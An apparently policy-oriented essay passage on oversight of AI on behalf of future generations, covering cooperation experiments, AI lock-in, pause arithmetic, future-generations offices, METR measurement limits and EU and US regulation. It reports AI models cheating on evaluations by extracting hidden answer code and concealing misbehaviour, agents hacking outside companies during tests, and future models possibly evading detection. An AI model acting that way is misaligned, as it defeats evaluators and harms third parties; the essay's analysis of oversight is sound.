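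Thompson replied that family ties weaken over generations, while some policies have their main effects a century or more from now. He also argued that representation comes before questions of justice. In his view, democracies give citizens a voice whether or not they hold the right theory of justice, so future citizens should have a voice too. This second argument is less convincing, because appointing a proxy gives a voice to the proxy, not to future citizens. The stronger case for a proxy is that decisions might improve, but whether they would again depends on evidence.

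### Two experiments on providing for the next group

*Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 *Nature* paper by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes a game in which people could use up a resource that later players needed. Each "generation" was a group of five with a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

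When members decided individually, 68% of them cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer, but that was not enough to preserve the pool. If four people take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. Of 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a pool, and by the fourth generation none did.

In another 20 games, each member voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median, or middle, amount. If three people vote for 10 and two for 20, the median is 10 and the group takes 50. Every pool survived in every generation. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared others would not, and the share of cooperators rose to 88%.

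A rough calculation separates the effect of the rule change from the effect of the change in people's behaviour. If each person independently has a 68% chance of cooperating, all five will cooperate about 15% of the time, but at least three will cooperate about 81% of the time. If the chance rises to 88%, at least three will cooperate nearly 99% of the time. So the rule change would have saved most of the pools, and the change in behaviour would have saved most of the rest.

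The vote had to bind everyone to be effective. In a further 20 games, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this arrangement, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five members. An agreement on the pace of AI development that bound only three of five frontier developers would have the same weakness.

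Nobody in this game spoke for later players, so the result gives some support to the view that consideration is enough. But the result depends on a majority that already cares about those players, because a purely selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of adding a proxy for future generations. They put students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into groups of three, each representing a generation. The first group could share 3,600 yen (Option A) or 2,700 yen (Option B). Choosing A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, and choosing B did not. Each group had ten minutes to talk and could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

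In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate for the groups that followed. Her pay still depended on her group's choice, so she had no financial reason to do it well. Groups with such a member chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

Of the 33 proxies whose final opinion was clear, 23 favoured the sustainable option. So did 54% of the other people in their groups, compared with 28% of people in groups without a proxy. This is some evidence for Thompson's view that a role can change what its holder argues for, and that others may listen.

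Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify "prosocial" participants, who prefer outcomes that are good and fair for others as well as themselves. The proxy made the most difference in groups with at least one member who was not prosocial. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a proxy chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the 9 without one. When all three members were prosocial, 8 of the 14 groups with a proxy chose it, compared with 7 of the 16 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting works when most people already care about later generations, and a proxy may help when they do not, so the two may suit different societies.

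The second experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. It has 60 group decisions but only 12 chains, and groups in the same chain were not independent, because each could see what earlier groups had done. Among the first groups in each chain, which had nothing to copy, five out of seven with a proxy chose the sustainable option, compared with one out of five without. Among the last (fifth) groups, two out of seven with a proxy chose it, compared with three out of five without. Kamijo and colleagues also warned that Japanese students may have tried to do what their professors seemed to want.

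Neither experiment can show how people treat the unborn, because the "next generation" consisted of living participants. In Kochi, the players could even see them in the waiting room. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* describes a similar game in which the next group took part about seven days later, a gap far less than a century. More importantly, the players knew exactly which choice would hurt later groups and by how much, while a proxy who watches a frontier developer has to find that out.

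People may also favour some future generations over others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, in which people made more sustainable choices when they believed the benefits would go to future members of their own group. The second study found this effect when the groups were nationalities, Japanese and Chinese. A national office for future generations might have the same bias, although Thompson noted that today's borders matter less the further ahead one looks.

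### AI and lock-in

Lock-in is a choice or state of affairs that later generations cannot undo. Humans have already caused it by wiping out species. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could also make it possible to lock in values and institutions. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they claim, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution that would pursue almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

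Regimes have usually failed because rulers died, foreign armies invaded, soldiers joined a revolt or new technology favoured people with other values. AI systems need not age or die. A regime that relied on loyal AI systems would not need human soldiers who might change sides, so it would solve Juvenal's problem of who guards the guards, but only for the people who set it up.

The argument needs three things to be possible.

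- The institution must preserve its goals without losing detail. It could store whole artificial minds and ask them how the founders would have judged a new case.
- It must have AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully and do not drift away from them.
- It must be strong enough to stop anyone else from overthrowing it, and robust enough to survive natural disasters.

Preserving information is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, which is why the copies need to be in different places.

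Forethought acknowledges that faithful AI systems are the weakest part of the plan. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an advanced AI system has the goals its designers intended. Even if someone finds out how, the system would have to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learned. The institution could ask many slightly different systems and follow the majority, but that removes only random drift. If the same experience pushed them all in the same direction, the majority would be wrong too. The institution could also restart old copies of the system or forbid the kinds of reasoning that cause drift. Forethought thinks the institution could probably remove any internal drift it wanted to, but admits that no argument rules out every source of drift.

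Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime willing to stop all progress would face fewer surprises. They give at least a 20% chance that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible. These are judgments that no experiment could test. Even if such an institution is feasible, people may never want it, and the world's powers may never agree to build it. If thoughtful societies all end up with similar values, there may also be fewer futures to choose between than assumed in the argument.

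Lock-in may also have no specific date, so an overseer who waits for one obviously irreversible decision might never see it. Forethought considers a feature of the future locked in once far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance than before. By that definition, a society could slide into lock-in over centuries, first making itself stable for a few decades and then extending the period. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, the chance that it has done so is about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000.

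Even so, the possibility makes Thompson's narrow mandate more useful than it first appears, because locking in values would take away later people's power to decide. A trustee need not oppose every kind of permanence, since basic rights or a lasting ban on weapons that could end civilisation may protect that power. Forethought suggests that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

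### Caution or speed

A trustee for future generations could argue for either slowing AI down or speeding it up, so her role alone does not determine her position. An irreversible mistake would harm everyone who came later, but a delay would deprive those same people of wealth, knowledge and medicine.

A simple calculation shows what divides them. Suppose safe AI would improve each of the next T years by the same amount, and a catastrophe would remove all of that benefit. A pause of d years loses at most d years of benefit. If the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by p, it preserves pT years of benefit on average, so it is worthwhile if pT exceeds d. The table applies this to a two-year pause. The figure of 200,000 years is illustrative, but John and MacAskill point out that humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical species.

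| Assumption | How far the pause must lower the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Benefits last 100 years | 2 percentage points |
| Benefits last 200,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| Benefits last 200,000 years, and AI would also have ended other dangers that carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year | About 0.2 percentage points |
| AI makes the world 5% richer every year without end, and welfare rises in step with wealth | Roughly 9 percentage points |

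A long future favours caution at first, because a two-year delay is a tiny part of 200,000 years. But once waiting has dangers of its own, the length of the future hardly matters, since a catastrophe would destroy the same future whether it came from going ahead or from waiting. For the trustee, a pause is then right only if it removes more risk than it leaves in place. The case for speed is strongest if growth never ends, because a two-year delay would then leave every later year about 9% poorer. But endless growth is also the hardest assumption to defend. If progress eventually levels off, the delay will hardly affect people living long afterwards.

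Someone who argues for caution must assume that the worst outcomes are permanent and that a pause would make them less likely. A pause may make them more likely if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. Someone who argues for speed must assume that later people could repair most of the harm, or that other dangers are large and AI would reduce them. She must also distinguish the interests of future people from those of people alive now. Much of the urgency comes from people who are ill or poor today. Their claim is serious, but they already have votes and representatives.

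Thompson's trustee would lean towards caution wherever lock-in is plausible, because her job is to protect future people's ability to choose, which they would keep even if they inherited less wealth. She might favour speed if she believed a dictatorship would otherwise build the technology first. Either way, her advice would rest on probabilities that are very hard to estimate.

### Offices for future generations

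Several governments have created offices for future people, but most have had modest powers and have not lasted long. The Commission for Future Generations of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, was among the strongest. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee. According to the World Future Council (2016), his remit included the environment, natural resources and science, and he could initiate bills.

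He could also examine any bill or regulation that might harm future generations and have his opinion attached to it. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) considers his power to delay legislation perhaps the most significant. Delay can give him strong leverage when a government must pass a law by a certain date. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* cites the World Future Council for the view that the commission had an informal veto.

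The commission began work in 2001 and closed in 2006, after a single term under Shoham, its only head. In 2021 five members of the Knesset proposed a new commission in a private bill, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* ("Future Generations Commission Bill"). The bill defined future generations as people not yet born who will at any time belong to Israel's population.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public and intervene in legal proceedings about the environment. In 2012 the government's reforms merged his office into the general ombudsman's, where a deputy with less independence took over the work. Hungary's new constitution, which took effect the same day, includes a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations.

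John and MacAskill conclude that offices with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Two closures are thin evidence for a general rule, but the incentive to close such offices is easy to understand. Abolishing one removes an obstacle for the government, and the people it represented cannot vote against the government at the next election. Thompson also expected trustees to have too little power more often than too much.

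Weaker bodies have lasted longer. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Public bodies must take the commissioner's recommendations seriously and publish a response, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport. In 2019 the Welsh first minister rejected the road, although a public inquiry had recommended it. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much Howe's opposition contributed.

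Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, which gives them a secure position but also the usual electoral incentives. The committee studies long-term questions and replies to a report on the future that each government submits. It rarely handles bills, so its influence comes mainly through debate.

The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take later generations into account in their decisions, but the declaration is not legally binding. They also took note of a proposal for a special envoy and planned a high-level meeting to review progress at the General Assembly session that opens in 2028. A government that ignores its promise before then faces few consequences.

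These bodies have had little to do with overseeing AI companies. Israel's commission and Hungary's separate office no longer existed when OpenAI was founded. Finland's committee has studied AI, and in 2021 its members questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at a hearing. They may have learned something from it, but they were not overseeing OpenAI. The Welsh commissioner's legal powers concern Welsh public bodies and do not extend to companies such as OpenAI.

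Nearly all the powers of these offices concern what governments and legislatures do. The decision to let OpenAI's cybersecurity test continue on 27 June 2026 never came before a parliament, so even an office that could delay any bill would have known nothing about it. Lawsuits on behalf of future generations can reach companies more directly, but only after someone has found out what the company did.

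### Designing a stronger proxy

Thompson rejected reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. One proposal would give members of environmental groups a second vote to elect these representatives, which violates equal voting. Another would give everyone a second vote, but the government would have to decide which candidates truly care about the future. Under both proposals, the representatives would still answer to living voters.

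Thompson preferred an independent body modelled loosely on the tribunes of ancient Rome, officials who defended the common people and could veto legislation. The modern body could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. It could suspend a measure that threatened future generations' democratic capacity, but a court would decide whether to overturn it. It could also require governments to publish and defend a statement whenever their actions would reduce that capacity. Thompson offered these powers only as possibilities to consider.

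John and MacAskill start with reforms that a hostile government would have less reason to abolish. They propose research institutes inside government that would set their own agenda and report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. A survey found that 91% of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful. Congress abolished it anyway, so an advisory body can be almost as vulnerable as one with veto power.

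Their second reform is a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for about two years on a high salary and give the government non-binding advice. Because members would not run for election or raise campaign money, they would have less reason to plan around election cycles. Ireland's 2016 Citizens' Assembly was temporary and had broader duties, but its work led to a referendum on the country's abortion ban and shaped the national climate plan. Thompson was similarly impressed by an assembly in British Columbia, whose members spent nine months studying the province's electoral system.

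Lawmakers would also have to publish posterity impact statements, which extend environmental impact assessments to all significant long-term effects. A bill in the UK's House of Lords would have required public bodies to consider effects at least 25 years ahead. Politicians who ignored a bad assessment would only be embarrassed under a mild version, but under a stricter one they might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. If a regulator applied the idea to frontier AI developers, each developer would probably write its own statement, so an independent reader would need access to the evidence behind it.

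The fourth proposal is far more ambitious and, as John and MacAskill say, speculative. A second house of the legislature would act only for future generations, and no bill could become law without its consent. Its members would be randomly selected citizens, perhaps with some randomly selected experts. To give them a reason to do the job well, the state would set their pensions decades later, based on how their decisions had turned out. The members of the house at that time could make this judgment, knowing that a later house would judge them in turn.

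This is an ingenious answer to the regress, because each overseer is accountable to a later one. It resembles Becker and Stigler's forfeited pension, except that the Judgment comes after some of the consequences are visible. But a pension can only motivate someone who lives to collect it. A member who serves at 40 and is assessed at 70 has a reason to think 30 years ahead. Beyond that, the scheme relies on the chain of later houses, which may be lenient. Legislators 30 years apart cannot bargain with each other, but both groups would benefit from a custom of approving generous pensions.

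## Seeing long-term effects early enough to act

Even a sincere proxy for people in 2150 has to find out what will affect them while there is still time to change it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

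A technology becomes harder to control as people build businesses and habits around it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes two further obstacles that Collingridge identified. Firms compete to improve the established technology instead of looking for alternatives, and groups with an interest in it shield it from criticism, often with the help of scientific experts.

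The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have controlled many dangerous technologies fairly well. Sometimes a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already understand its exhaust. In civil aviation and nuclear power, serious accidents are rare and hard to calculate in advance, but a limited number of skilled organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of safety.

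According to the same article, technologies have been harder to control when the way they cause harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends on how people respond to them, and when their capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI meets all three conditions. It does resemble nuclear power in that only a few companies build the most capable systems, but this helps more with imposing a remedy than with choosing one.

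Regulators have often responded to problems late. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making them cleaner. The article counts this pattern as a success only if natural conditions allow late controls to work. Lock-in, as Forethought describes it, would be a case where late controls do not work.

### Noticing, agreeing and acting

Remedying a danger takes time because someone has to notice it, people with authority have to agree what to do, and staff have to do it. In the Hugging Face case, noticing took the longest. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done about eight weeks after the first warning signs, and told the public a day later.

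Passing a law and bringing it into force usually takes longer than noticing that one might be needed. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, EU governments gave their final approval in May 2024, and the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. That took 64 months, not counting the time before the proposal when people were noticing that a law might be needed. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators were still recognizing the need for them during negotiations.

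METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far AI can advance in such a period. It is the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(D/7) over a delay of D months.

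| Stage of the EU AI Act | Months | Growth in the time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to final approval | 37 | 39-fold |
| Final approval to enforcement against general-purpose models | 27 | 14.5-fold |
| Whole period | 64 | 565-fold |

If the best system could do one-minute tasks at the start, its successor at the end could do tasks that take more than nine hours. Task length has grown faster since 2024, about tenfold a year according to the same post, although its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At tenfold a year, task length would grow nearly 180-fold in the 27 months between approval and enforcement alone.

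Because growth compounds, shortening any part of the delay by the same amount has the same effect. With a doubling every seven months, cutting 14 months from the delay reduces the total growth to a quarter of what it would have been. A better warning system that saves three months is worth having, but it will not help much if a government then spends three years negotiating.

A 565-fold longer task does not mean 565 times as much harm or ability. Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and AI agents did worse on messier work. The human experts were also new to each project, so a two-hour task might take less time for someone who already knew the code.

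The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can handle, not how long it can work alone, and it is only an average. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator can learn from these figures that systems are doing harder technical work, but not how those systems will change employment, elections or childhood over the next 50 years.

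How much a delay matters also depends on how legislators write the rule. A duty to report accidents may still make sense after AI has changed a great deal, while a numerical threshold can become outdated quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the bill's threshold would still have looked badly out of date within months.

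### How far ahead experts can see

Overseers could act earlier if experts could reliably predict what was coming. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the only systematic evidence on forecasts that reach 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and other educated forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change. The last of the forecasts could be checked in 2022.

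The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between its probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

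Expertise can therefore help people forecast over long periods, but only on some subjects, and the study gives little reason to expect that AI is one of them. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly so that forecasters would have a chance of being right. They also had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country.

The forecasts of nuclear war are more relevant to catastrophes. Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse with the same knowledge. So experts who have been right about ordinary events may still be wrong to dismiss a rare disaster. The two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better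 record does not help with the longest forecasts.

Many forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If a country has a 10% chance of changing its borders in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. People who start from 10% often stay too close to it. A proxy for future generations should be wary of this mistake, because small risks have more time to add up over the period she cares about. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, especially at 25 years.

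Experts have often underestimated exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline. The industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, a rate that makes it about nine times as large in ten years. But assuming that growth will never slow is no safer. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it will flatten.

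Current forecasts about AI are hard to compare. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a median of three years until AGI, while Winter and Bullock rely only on "a real possibility" that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. These forecasts predict different things, so both could be right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observed that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that people may have stopped collecting the data needed to check them. Anyone who forecasts AI's effects by 2050 should at least name the measurement that would prove the forecast wrong, and preferably say who will keep taking it.

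### When the tests run out

An overseer who distrusts forecasts can measure what the newest systems do now, though METR has found this increasingly difficult too. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. If the agent succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few results can change it greatly.

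METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

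| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore depended more on the company it was evaluating once its own measurement had failed.

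Longer tasks would help for a while. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times METR's 16-hour limit. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would grow tenfold in about two years, or in about one year at the faster recent rate. METR would then need month-long tasks and skilled people willing to spend a month on each.

Good behaviour may also become harder to interpret. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR might be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

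### Choosing steps that people can undo

Because foresight is poor, Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to favour technologies with low fixed costs and short lead times. Many small power stations, for example, leave more options than a few huge ones, although society gives up some economies of scale. He was suspicious of projects that needed large units, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, all of which are features of the data centres behind frontier AI.

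Some steps in AI are much easier to undo than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. But once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall every copy. The same is true if someone steals the weights, so Winter and Bullock regard security against theft as a way to preserve future choices.

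Collingridge also wanted different interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide in advance whom a technology will affect. This gap is serious for future generations, because almost any permanent choice will affect them and they cannot use a veto themselves. A veto helps when a group wants to prevent an irreversible step, but it causes further delay if every group has to agree before anyone can stop something harmful.

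### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments can respond faster if they negotiate rules before the danger arrives. One way to do this is with an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event happens. For example, a law might require a developer to keep a model off the internet if the model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert a week. If officials needed two months to confirm that a model had reached that level and one month to enforce the rule, the time horizon would grow by about 35% in those three months at the seven-month doubling rate, compared with 565-fold during the making of the EU AI Act. People would still have to negotiate the rule, but they could do so before companies have a finished product to defend.

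The main objection is that people will rewrite a trigger when they reach it. Promising to stop is easy while the danger is hypothetical, but once the trigger is reached, stopping may mean losing customers to a rival. The people who made the promise may also control its wording. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A legislature could put the trigger in law so that a company cannot change it alone. Legislatures are slow, which makes a rule hard to pass but also hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by the US Congress became law in 2023. Because a bad threshold would be equally hard to remove, Winter and Bullock would let an agency update definitions such as "frontier model", with elected politicians overseeing it. But the agency could then easily weaken the trigger too. The legislature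 could require its own approval for any change that exempts models already covered, while leaving the agency free to add new ones.

Some rewriting of triggers is also justified, because people set the early ones with little knowledge. If the original trigger was public, outsiders can learn even from an unjustified change that the company has come close to a point it once considered dangerous, but this is useful only if someone is able to respond.

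A company may not need to rewrite anything if it can argue that it has not reached the trigger. Suppose a law set the trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below it under METR's usual scoring method, but well above it if METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated. Whoever chose the scoring method would therefore decide whether the law applied. California had a similar difficulty with the Hugging Face break-in, which an official said did not meet the state's reporting threshold. An independent body should decide whether a developer has reached a trigger, and should probably choose the scoring method before it sees the results.

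### Keeping capacity in reserve

Governments can't write triggers for dangers that nobody has imagined. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose preparing for a wider range of possibilities. Under what they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build their ability to regulate later. They would require confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for more testing and hire more technical staff. They might also keep a reserve corps of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would probably be too late.

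They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They think even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify a measure's cost. This is a reasonable case for a much larger budget, but it would support nearly any measure that might help, so it gives little guidance about which to choose.

One objection to the plan is that a government with more power to intervene will use it too soon or for bad purposes. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. They think the US government abused powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries in its dispute with Anthropic, when the Department of War used them to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need to act quickly in similar ways in a real emergency. As a compromise, they propose building up knowledge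 and staff first, since these are harder to turn against citizens than a power to seize or shut down a company.

Knowledge and staff do not shorten the time it takes to agree on action by much if politicians still have to pass a law before anyone can act. Winter and Bullock would wait for clearer evidence before imposing costly rules, partly because regulations are hard to remove once they exist. Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to remove too. A government that followed Winter and Bullock's advice would be better informed when it made its decision, but it could face a larger industry with more to lose.

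Governments can also abandon preparations before they are needed, even ones that take little effort. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government eventually abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

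## Public regulators

A public regulator may have the legal power to order a company to stop, which no journalist, professor or hired tester has. To use that power well, it also needs staff who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and a way to examine the model in time. In 2026, the public bodies with the strongest powers over frontier developers were often not the ones that knew the most about those developers' models.

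### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a spokesman said in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, so the office formally has all four parts of oversight.

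In May 2026 EU officials still depended on companies to volunteer their models. OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's testing institute had already tested Mythos, although it cannot compel companies to provide their models. The Commission can now order an evaluation, and by September it was building its own secure test environments.

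The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but their work included promoting AI research and business use, so many fewer of them dealt with the safety of frontier models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then investigate. This lets people outside the Commission prompt an investigation, though developers hold most of the evidence that would justify an alert.

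The first investigation into safety incidents began with the companies' own reports. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by their models before telling the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported their remarks a day after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The AI Office later judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

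The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

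Every publicly known enforcement step against frontier developers by early December was a request for information. That is a reasonable way to begin, because a fine or a recall needs evidence, but the company's answer is still its own account. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to proceed to evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

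The Act may not cover the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that reaches another company's servers. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the office will have little authority over the most capable models until the companies decide to sell them.

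### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

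Nobody in the state government has to approve the framework. A company breaks the law if it promises a great deal and falls short, but it can comply easily by promising little. The law therefore helps outsiders hold a company to its word but does not set the level of safety. The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older state laws instead.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee them. The shorter deadline helps only once a company knows what happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed about eight weeks to learn that, and a 72-hour rule would then have brought the report forward by at most 12 days.

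The penalties vary widely. The table shows the largest fine that a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face, and how long the company would take to earn that much.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million (3% of turnover) | 11 days |
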